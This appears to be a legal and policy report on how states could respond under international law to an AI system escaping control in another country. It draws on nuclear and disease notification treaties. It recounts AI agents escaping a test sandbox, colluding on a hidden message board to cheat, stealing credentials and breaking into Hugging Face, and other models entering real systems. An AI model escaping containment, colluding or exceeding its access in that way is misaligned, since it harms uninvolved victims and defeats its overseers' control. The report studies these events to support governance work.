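# How other states could lawfully respond to a loss of AI control in one country

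## What a loss of control would look like, and the rules states start from

A loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its developer's intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct it. The harm can cross borders. A system that escapes a company's control in one state can run on rented computers in a second and disable hospitals or power grids in a third. The affected governments will want to know what they may lawfully do. They might demand information, offer engineers, impose sanctions, or shut the system down remotely themselves.

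International law, the rules that bind states in their dealings with one another, determines which of those steps they may take. States have no treaty for this case, so the answer has to come from treaties on nuclear accidents and epidemics, the general law on when one state is legally responsible to another, the rules on intervention and force, and the powers of the UN Security Council. The two main parties are the country of origin, on whose territory a developer built or ran the system when it lost control of it, and the affected state, which the system harms or is likely to harm.

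### What counts as a loss of control

Researchers and legislators define loss of control differently. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use the term for situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing such incidents, applies it to systems operating outside anyone's control, using wording from a scientific assessment, the International AI Safety Report. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader, covering any system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, which on a literal reading would include much ordinary software with bugs.

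Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety lab Apollo Research, compared these and other definitions and found that they differ on whether control can be regained. The International AI Safety Report defines a loss of control as leaving no clear path to recovery, while the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act does not. The stricter definition is of little use to a government deciding whether to act, because nobody can know in the first week of an emergency whether control will ever return. But the government can observe whether anyone is able to stop the system at that point.

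Stix and colleagues also sort cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). The mildest cases, which they call "deviation", cause some damage but are fairly easy to contain, and the damage falls below the economic threshold that US agencies use for events of national importance. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. They plotted twelve scenarios from the literature, using economic impact as a proxy for both measures, and they caution that the boundaries are not exact. Most of the legal questions arise in the bounded range, because a deviation is usually a matter for the company and the local police, and no state would exist to bring a claim after a strict loss of control.

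Misuse differs from a loss of control because the system is doing what its users want. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model Claude for espionage. Claude carried out most of the operation by itself, but people chose the targets and supervised the work. In an ordinary malfunction, the software fails and the operator switches it off. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment, where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "pure" malfunction, and argue that either could set off a loss of control. The technical cause therefore does not determine whether an incident is a loss of control. A crashed hospital database is a malfunction, and it would become a loss of control only if the software went on acting and resisted every attempt to halt it.

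Finally, in a deliberate state cyberattack, a government intends the harm and can usually call off the attack. The categories can overlap, as when a thief steals a model, uses it to attack a target and then cannot stop it. They may also look identical to the victim on the first day, and a government that mistakes an accident for an attack may respond with force.

### The nearest real case

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a widely used library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. It had switched off some of their safeguards for the test and placed them in an environment that was supposed to have no open connection to the internet. The models got out and searched for the answers to the test. The dates below come from the companies' own accounts, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road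 ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) using the internet without permission; the leaders who handle a related security incident in July do not grasp the significance |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access after OpenAI has repaired the affected system |
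| 11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face begins |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI's own monitoring raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that the models were its own |

Hugging Face, the victim, found the intruder. Nobody knew the source of the intrusion until nine days after it began, and it was discovered partly by luck. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 16 July, before it knew that its own models were responsible. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that had turned up in its internal investigation. Hugging Face replied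 that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same event.

OpenAI's first statement gave a more favorable impression of the company. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is true of its own network, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had gone public. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had received a report.

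Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but on 23 July The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had notified the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity. The FBI declined to comment. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reports that a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing. Neither company mentioned telling a foreign government in its announcements, and since both are American, there was little reason to consider it.

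Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the agents' behaviour independently and without payment. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and they did not check OpenAI's report. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account for events before 7 July and after 13 July.

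For eleven days, from 8 to 19 July, the agents acted outside their developer's intentions while the people able to stop them did not know what was happening. Those people still had the power to intervene. Once OpenAI understood, it began to halt the test runs, and it later locked away the model mainly responsible. The episode therefore looks like a deviation on the scale of loss of control that Stix and colleagues propose. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party from start to finish on their own. OpenAI described it as a "warning shot" that loss-of-control incidents are now possible.

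Other disclosures followed within weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three incidents that the company reported on 30 July. Claude models had entered real computer systems after an outside testing environment mistakenly gave them internet access. According to Capacity's *Three labs, one containment failure* (2026), Meta then disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into an unnamed company after a similar mistake by an outside evaluator.

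On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute admitted in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute had deliberately given them internet access. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it briefed the country's National Cyber Security Centre the same day. That was much faster than anything in the OpenAI case. Because the institute is part of the British state, a foreign victim of its test would have had a government to hold to account from the outset, whereas a foreign victim of OpenAI's test would first have had to show why the United States should answer for a private company.

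### An invented emergency

No state has yet had to decide how to respond to an AI system that is out of human control in another state. A hypothetical case shows what that decision would involve.

A company in State A loses control of an AI system. Copies of the system run in data centres in A and on servers it has rented in State C. By day 5, 40 hospitals in State B have lost their computer systems. A needs ten days to shut the copies down. B has the technical means to disable the servers within hours, but doing so would also cut A's emergency telephone lines.

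A could respond in three ways. In the first variant, A can cope because it has the engineers and the legal powers, it keeps B informed, and the ten-day schedule is realistic. In the second, A is willing to remove the copies but unable to, because it lacks the skills, the equipment or the authority over the company, and the ten-day schedule is optimistic. In the third, A's officials know where the system came from but conceal it, by denial or silence, while they try to fix the problem quietly.

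The legal tests depend on these details. Lives are at stake in B because of the hospitals and in A because of the telephone lines, so B cannot present its own action as harmless. The gap between hours and ten days raises the question of whether B has to act itself or could wait. Part of the problem is on C's territory, although C has done nothing except host companies that rent out servers.

B would also be acting on little information. On 16 July 2026, five days after the intrusion into its systems began, Hugging Face could describe what the attacker had done but still could not name the model. By day 5, B may well have traced the hostile traffic to particular buildings in A and C, but that would not show who had released the system or whether A's government was behind it.

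### What the country of origin could do first

Unlike other states, State A can order the company to stop, search its offices, seize machines or cut their power with few limits under international law, because it would be acting within its own borders. Whether A's domestic law gives officials those powers, and ensures they learn of the problem in time, depends a great deal on which country A is.

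The US Congress has passed no law on how companies should report AI incidents, what counts as an incident, or who investigates, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Covino and colleagues add that no federal rule requires a company to report incidents involving models it uses only internally, and the model chiefly responsible in July was one of these. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had already written that the administration's AI Action Plan left open questions about implementation and legal authority. Days after OpenAI's announcement, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed a bill to create a Commerce Department post overseeing AI security, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In August, the head of US policy at LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, was still asking for mandatory reporting and "well-defined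 government response capabilities" at an event the institute co-hosted. An American government in State A's position would have to work largely from general powers that Congress wrote with other dangers in mind.

Some US states have gone further. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Developers must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Covino and colleagues judge that the July incident probably fell below the thresholds of these laws, so a company could keep an event of that size to itself. If the company in State A came under California's law, it would very likely have to report the outage at forty hospitals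 within a day of learning the facts. But the report would go to authorities in California, and a duty to report does not give anyone the power to switch a system off.

China is fitting AI into its existing general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes how the national emergency plan of February 2025 placed AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In September 2025 the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards issued guidelines that apply the same phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

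This gives Chinese officials a chain of command and a habit of mobilising resources quickly, which the United States lacks for AI. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing rules mainly address harmful content and conventional security problems, and that preparation for catastrophic risks remains underdeveloped.

Across the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. The accompanying voluntary Code of Practice allows providers two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so companies have less reason to delay reporting while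 they take legal advice.

Reporting a loss of control helps only if the recipient knows how to respond. Somani and colleagues found that none of the safety frameworks companies have published sets a clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail altogether if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Governments also depend on the developer's knowledge. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted in the International Bar Association magazine's *Artificial intelligence* coverage, said that public authorities lack the companies' technical expertise and their view of what happens inside the models. Even a well-meaning government could lose the ability to cope within a few days.

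A's law also stops at A's border. A's police cannot enter a data centre in C, so it is up to C to deal with the copies there under its own law, assuming it knows about them.

### The rules that bind the other states

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive authority over its territory and its independence from other states. Without A's permission, B's police may not make an arrest in A, and B's officials may not enter a data centre there and shut it down. Governments disagree about how far sovereignty also protects against interference over a network. Some hold that any unauthorised entry into computers on their territory violates it, while others require physical damage or a loss of function. B's plan to disable A's servers, which would also take down A's emergency lines, would cause enough disruption to violate A's sovereignty under most versions of the rule.

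Sovereignty also imposes duties. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Lawyers derive a duty of due diligence from decisions like this. It requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent harm abroad, so a state can meet it even if the harm occurs.

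The obligations come mainly from treaties and customary law. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that have joined it. Customary law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them and accept them as law. It binds nearly all states, including those that never signed anything, but it grows out of state practice, and there is no practice yet on runaway AI. A lawyer advising B would first check whether A and B share a relevant treaty, such as one on warnings or mutual assistance, and then argue from general customary rules.

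The Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001, are the usual starting point for the consequences of breaking an obligation. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily and accept much of their content as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or failure to act is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations.

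That definition includes neither harm nor intent. The fact that forty hospitals were disabled therefore does not prove that A has broken the law. A's lack of intent to cause harm does not excuse it either, if the obligation is one that a state can breach by carelessness.

Attribution is the legal step that treats the conduct of a person, body or system as the conduct of a state. The conduct of ministries, police forces and other state organs is attributed automatically. A private company's conduct ordinarily isn't, unless the government instructed, directed or controlled the company, gave it public powers to exercise, or later adopted the conduct as its own. How these tests apply to an AI system that nobody was directing is disputed. B can more easily rely on what A's officials did themselves. If they conceal the source, the concealment is A's own conduct, and the remaining question is whether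 A had a duty to disclose the source.

A state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it and make good the damage. The same standard applies to B's response. B may disconnect its own hospitals from the internet, criticise A in public or expel A's diplomats without breaching any obligation. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion. Disabling servers in A would very probably breach an obligation that B owes to A, and B would then need an excuse. The Articles recognise six, which they call "circumstances precluding wrongfulness".

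| Excuse | When it applies | In the invented emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The other state validly agreed to the act, and the act stays within what it agreed to | A invites B's engineers to disable the servers |
| Self-defence | The act is a lawful response to an armed attack under the UN Charter | B would have to show that the hospital failures amount to an armed attack, and by whom |
| Countermeasure | The act answers a prior wrongful act by the other state and involves no force | B suspends a trade agreement because A is concealing the source |
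| Force majeure | An irresistible force or unforeseen event, outside the state's control, makes it materially impossible to comply | A argues that it could not have stopped the copies; the plea fails if A caused the situation or accepted the risk |
| Distress | The person acting has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people in their care | A poor fit: the classic case is a captain who shelters from a storm in a foreign port |
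| Necessity | The act is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril, and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed | B disables the servers to save its patients, at the price of A's emergency lines |

B's choice of excuse depends on how A behaves. Consent is most likely where A wants help. B can take countermeasures only if A has done something wrong, which is easiest to argue where A conceals the loss of control and may be impossible where A is competently doing all it can. Necessity requires no wrongdoing by A, so B could in principle plead it in every variant and even against C. Its other conditions are so strict because it applies so broadly.

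Two limits apply to all six excuses. Under Article 26, none of them can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states may not depart from it even by agreement, such as the bans on aggression and genocide. Under Article 27, an excuse lasts only as long as the circumstances behind it. The article leaves open whether the state that relied on the excuse must pay for the damage. Even if necessity covered B's shutdown of the servers, B would have to stop interfering once the danger had passed, and A could still present a claim on behalf of the people whose emergency calls did not go through.

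## Duties to warn other countries

On day 5, most of the information B needs is in A. The company there can identify the system, list the servers it has rented and describe how it gets into hospital networks, while B's officials know little beyond the failures themselves. No treaty contains a duty specific to AI that would require A to share this information. But states have accepted duties to warn one another about nuclear accidents and outbreaks of disease, and these are the obvious models for a duty covering AI. A vaguer, general duty to warn of emergencies may also already apply.

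### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 of the Chernobyl power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell its neighbours or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear energy. On Monday morning a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than a thousand kilometres away. The staff first suspected their own reactor. Swedish scientists then worked out from the wind and the mix of particles that the source was in the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats asked Soviet officials in Moscow, the officials denied knowing of an accident. The Soviet news agency published a few sentences about the accident that evening, more than two and a half days after the explosion.

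No treaty on warnings bound the Soviet Union when it stayed silent about Chernobyl. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, explains why. Ships and aircraft had long had binding international safety rules, but a power plant stays in one country, and governments had treated its safety as that country's business. After the Three Mile Island accident in the United States in 1979, several governments wanted a convention on nuclear emergencies. Experts thought negotiating one would take too long, so they first wrote advisory guidelines, which the IAEA issued in 1984 and 1985. After Chernobyl, states negotiated two binding treaties in four months. One, the Assistance Convention, deals with foreign help. The IAEA's members adopted the other, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), on 26 September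 1986, five months after the explosion.

### What the Early Notification Convention requires

The duty to notify arises when an accident meets three conditions. First, it must involve a facility or activity on the Convention's list, which includes any nuclear reactor, fuel plant or waste facility, and the transport of nuclear fuel. Second, radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. Third, the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that could matter for radiological safety in another state. A state therefore has to warn others before anyone abroad is harmed.

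The duty falls on the state even if a private company runs the plant. A similar rule for AI would make B's legal position much simpler, because A's own failure to notify would be the breach and B would not need to attribute the company's conduct to A.

A state in this position must notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, every state that the release has physically affected or may affect. The Convention requires this notice "forthwith" but sets no limit in hours. The first notice covers what happened, when, and where. The state must then promptly supply whatever information it has on the cause, the likely course of the accident, the make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements, and the protective steps it has taken or planned outside the plant. It must also send updates and, as far as reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected states.

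An equivalent list for AI would include the model's identity, the location of its copies, the passwords it has stolen and the software flaws it exploits. Some of this is more dangerous to share than a radiation reading, since other attackers could use a description of an unrepaired flaw to get in. The Convention allows a state to supply information in confidence, which would partly solve this problem if A trusts B to keep the information secret.

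Under the Convention, the state where the accident happened decides whether the release is significant enough for other states to require notification, and the IAEA has no power to enter and check. A separate article permits but does not require notification of accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would notify voluntarily. Disputes about the Convention can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins, and many have.

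In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 in the air, but no government reported an accident. Scientists concluded that the most likely source was in the southern Urals. Russia denied that any accident had happened there. The concentrations were too low to endanger people elsewhere in Europe, so the duty to notify may never have arisen, but nobody could compel Russia to provide the facts that would have shown whether it had.

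The IAEA runs a round-the-clock emergency centre. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, the centre helps coordinate the response to events with possible radiological consequences, whatever their cause, including some outside the strict scope of the two conventions. A similar centre for AI could be useful even to states that had not yet agreed on a binding duty to warn.

### How disease reporting works

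The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, have a more elaborate procedure. The regulations, whose current version dates from 2005, bind 196 parties. Each party's central duty is to report any event that may constitute a "public health emergency of international concern".

National officials assess urgent reports within 48 hours, using a decision chart in Annex 2. Four conditions always require notification: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, a new type of human influenza, and SARS. For anything else, officials ask four questions:

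1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. It must then keep sending details such as laboratory results, case numbers and deaths. Officials do not need to know the cause of an outbreak before they report it, which is an advantage over a rule that requires a finished investigation.

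The WHO may also act on unofficial reports, such as those from the press, doctors or other governments. It says that more than 60 per cent of first reports of outbreaks reach it informally. Before acting on an unofficial report, it must consult the country concerned and try to verify the report there, and the country has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the country refuses an offer to collaborate, the WHO may share its information with other states when the risk is large enough to justify it. It cannot send investigators without the country's permission.

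### The start of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, sent hospitals an internal notice about pneumonia of unknown cause. The notice soon leaked online. The WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December from a statement on the city health commission's website and from an alert on ProMED, a mailing list for disease outbreaks. It asked China for verification on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January. The International Health Regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours.

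The system for using unofficial reports had worked, and the WHO had put the question to the right government within a day. Later delays were longer. China announced on 9 January that the cause was a new coronavirus. Scientists in Shanghai published its genome on 11 January without official permission, and the authorities closed the scientists' laboratory the next day. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to declare an international emergency. The WHO declared one on 30 January.

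An independent panel, which the WHO set up after its members asked for a review, concluded in 2021 that the declaration could have come at least a week earlier. It also criticized other governments, many of which did little in February 2020 despite the warning. The panel wanted the WHO to have the power to publish outbreak information without a government's approval and to send investigators at short notice.

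States gave it neither power when they amended the regulations in June 2024. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and create an implementation committee and a new financing arrangement. They keep Annex 2's four questions and the 24-hour limit. The amendments have been in force for most parties since 19 September 2025. The United States rejected them, so they do not bind it.

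### What an AI treaty could take from each

| | Early Notification Convention | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed type of facility and a possible release across a border | Four named diseases, or two "yes" answers out of four |
| Time limit | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after an assessment that may take up to 48 |
| Verification | None by the IAEA; other states measure radiation themselves | The WHO can ask questions and use unofficial reports but needs permission to enter |
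| Protection for a state that reports honestly | Hardly any | Limits on excessive travel and trade restrictions, with weak enforcement |

The health trigger suits AI better than a list of facilities, which would go out of date quickly and would not cover a system that had copied itself to rented servers. In the invented emergency, the answers to all four questions about B's outage would be yes if "public health" were replaced by "public safety". But because the test is flexible, officials who would prefer not to report can persuade themselves that the answers are no. The four named diseases guard against this, and an AI treaty would need a few similar entries, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's control.

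A loss of AI control differs from a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak most in how hard it is for other states to verify. Sweden could expose the Chernobyl accident because radiation drifts across borders and any well-equipped laboratory can identify it. Infected travellers also carry evidence of an outbreak abroad. But a state that receives hostile network traffic cannot tell from the traffic alone which model is behind it. The nuclear convention can work to some extent without inspections because neighbouring states can detect radiation themselves. A loss of AI control would be easier to conceal, so a duty to warn that relied only on states' honesty would be weaker.

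A country that honestly reports a danger can also suffer economic losses as a result. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned or restricted travel from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill at genetic sequencing. The health regulations require a government that goes beyond WHO advice to have scientific grounds and to choose the least restrictive measure that will work, but no body enforces these limits. A nuclear accident brings similar losses, and in May 1986, after Chernobyl, the European Community suspended many food imports from Eastern Europe.

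If A warned B on the first day, other governments might ban the company's products or block traffic from A's cloud providers. They might also use A's own report as evidence against it. If A kept quiet, it would face these consequences only if someone found out. A treaty could weaken this incentive to keep quiet by providing that a prompt warning is not an admission of a breach and by limiting restrictions against states that give one. South Africa's experience suggests that states would find it hard to keep to those limits in an emergency.

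### General duties that might already apply

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI, which disclosed the incident, reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. Neither the nuclear convention nor the health regulations entitled Australia to a warning from the United States. They would apply to an AI incident only if it led to harm they already cover, for example if a system caused a radioactive release or helped someone spread a pathogen.

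The closest general rule is Article 17 of the International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. These articles are separate from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the Commission also finished in 2001. Under Article 17, the state where a hazardous activity takes place must notify any state likely to be affected by an emergency, without delay and by the fastest means it has, and provide all relevant information available. This rule would fit A's position on day 1 very well.

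Article 1, however, limits the articles to activities that risk significant harm "through their physical consequences". According to the Commission's commentary, this excludes harm from, for instance, a state's monetary policy. The harm must come from a physical quality of the activity itself. The commentary's example is a weapons store, which the articles cover because the explosives might blow up by accident, not because someone might fire the weapons in a war.

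The weapons example suggests that the articles don't cover the harm to B's patients, although B could argue that they are physically suffering and that the system reached them through real machines in A. The articles comfortably cover a data centre whose batteries could burn and send toxic smoke over a border, but not code that travels over a network and disables a hospital abroad, because that damage comes from what the code does and not from any physical property of the building where it runs. The Medicare incident falls further outside the articles because it caused no reported physical damage. The articles are also not a treaty, and support for an emergency duty to notify is strongest in environmental matters.

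Customary law gives B a better argument. In *Corfu Channel* the International Court of Justice also found that Albania should have warned shipping of the mines, and B could say that due diligence requires the same of any state that knows of a serious danger to others on its territory. Warning B would be much easier for A than shutting down servers, and it would let B disconnect hospitals before the system reached them. If A's government knew of the danger and said nothing, it would struggle to claim that it had taken reasonable steps. But the argument depends on what A's officials knew, and does not help B if the company has kept the danger from them.

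The UN's voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace deal mainly with warnings from victim states. In 2021, a UN group of government experts recommended that a victim state notify the state from which a harmful cyber operation appears to come, and that the notified state acknowledge the notice and take reasonable steps in response. Since 2024, the UN has also kept a directory of national contact points for such incidents. B would therefore have someone to call in A and C, and after the call A's government could no longer say it did not know.

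### Reports from companies to regulators

The EU and California rules on incident reporting require companies to report to public authorities. These reports can give a government the facts it needs to warn other countries, but the rules do not oblige it to do so. California's Senate Bill 53 provides for the state's emergency office to pass reports to other parts of the state government and to the federal government, but not to foreign governments. The European rules come closer to a cross-border warning system, although only among EU members, because reports go to the EU's AI Office, which serves 27 countries.

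Many reports may also come too late to warn other countries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compared both laws with reporting rules in health, finance and nuclear safety, and found that the AI rules mostly require harm to have occurred already. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers harm that has happened, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. Under the California law, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only once it has led to injury or similar damage. The only trigger the paper found that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

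The developer will often be the only one to see the danger at that early stage. It can tell that a model's weights have left its servers but may not know what happens to them afterwards. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry, and note that the party best placed to see the problem also has the least institutional incentive to report it. A national government that relies on its companies for information has the same gaps in its knowledge, and so does every country that relies on that government.

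### The US–China incident channel

The only intergovernmental arrangement aimed specifically at warnings of this kind is between the United States and China. The two countries held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that this channel ended with the change of administration in Washington. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks, and a first round followed in September as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

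At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements. China's statement refers to AI incidents, while the White House's refers to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said the next round of talks would take place by November, while China said it would take place in November.

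On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the dialogue to cover pre-release testing of advanced models. A week later, EconoTimes still found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after receiving an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

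It is unclear whether the November talks took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump said that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent stressed their agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the dialogue or the incident channel starting to operate. Officials may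 have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the summit itself as the planned exchange.

Earlier hotlines between the United States and China show why staffing and procedure matter. Karson and Koh recall in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. The two countries' defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and B's hospitals could fail well within that time.

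Karson and Koh, researchers at the think tank IAPS, propose a channel between civilian agencies with technical staff, which the two sides would use routinely so that it still works in an emergency. It would carry facts about malfunctions, thefts and losses of control, but not accusations or reports of attacks that a government has clearly carried out. Participation would be voluntary. They argue that this makes the channel cheap and politically feasible, which seems right, but it also lets a government that wants to hide an incident stay silent. The channel would also connect only two countries. If a system escaped in the United States and affected hospitals in Brazil, a channel between the United States and another country would not provide for warning Brazil.

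### Deciding when to warn

Gomez and colleagues have tried to fill the gap that the US–China statements left, by specifying which incidents deserve an international response. Their test has eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. Was AI a cause, and with how much confidence can anyone say so?
2. Do existing rules exclude the incident, for instance because it is military?
3. Did the AI assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or has the developer lost control?
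4. Does the incident share a root cause with others, so that they should be assessed together?
5. Has recognised harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Will permanent damage in one country have consequences in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The three possible outcomes are "escalate", which means that countries need to coordinate; "alert", which means that they should share information or offer support; and "discard", which means that no international response is necessary. An incident that meets the third criterion is escalated immediately, even if nobody has been harmed. Gomez and Machado's summary of the work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, justifies this on the grounds that there is little time to intervene and no single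 party can see the whole course of events. The rule is modelled on the health regulations' list of diseases that states must always report.

The team then applied the test to ten incidents.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason or complication |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude for espionage | Escalate | Met the conditions for immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok make sexualised fake images of real people | Escalate | Severe only when assessed as a group |
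| Researchers find an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbots contribute to users' psychological harm | Escalate | Severe only when assessed as a group |
| A coding agent publicly targets a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Operator and model unknown |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin in India | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Israeli military uses AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
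| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern across borders, hard to reverse |
| Russian-linked websites plant disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern across borders, hard to reverse |

Five incidents came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The test worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI cause. This is early evidence from ten cases that the designers chose and judged themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide some differently. The coding agent matters most here because it is the only case the paper files under loss of control, and it produced only an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator, which may have made it impossible to tell whether anyone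 had lost control of it. If so, the criterion meant to trigger the fastest response could be hard to apply when an unknown system is out of control.

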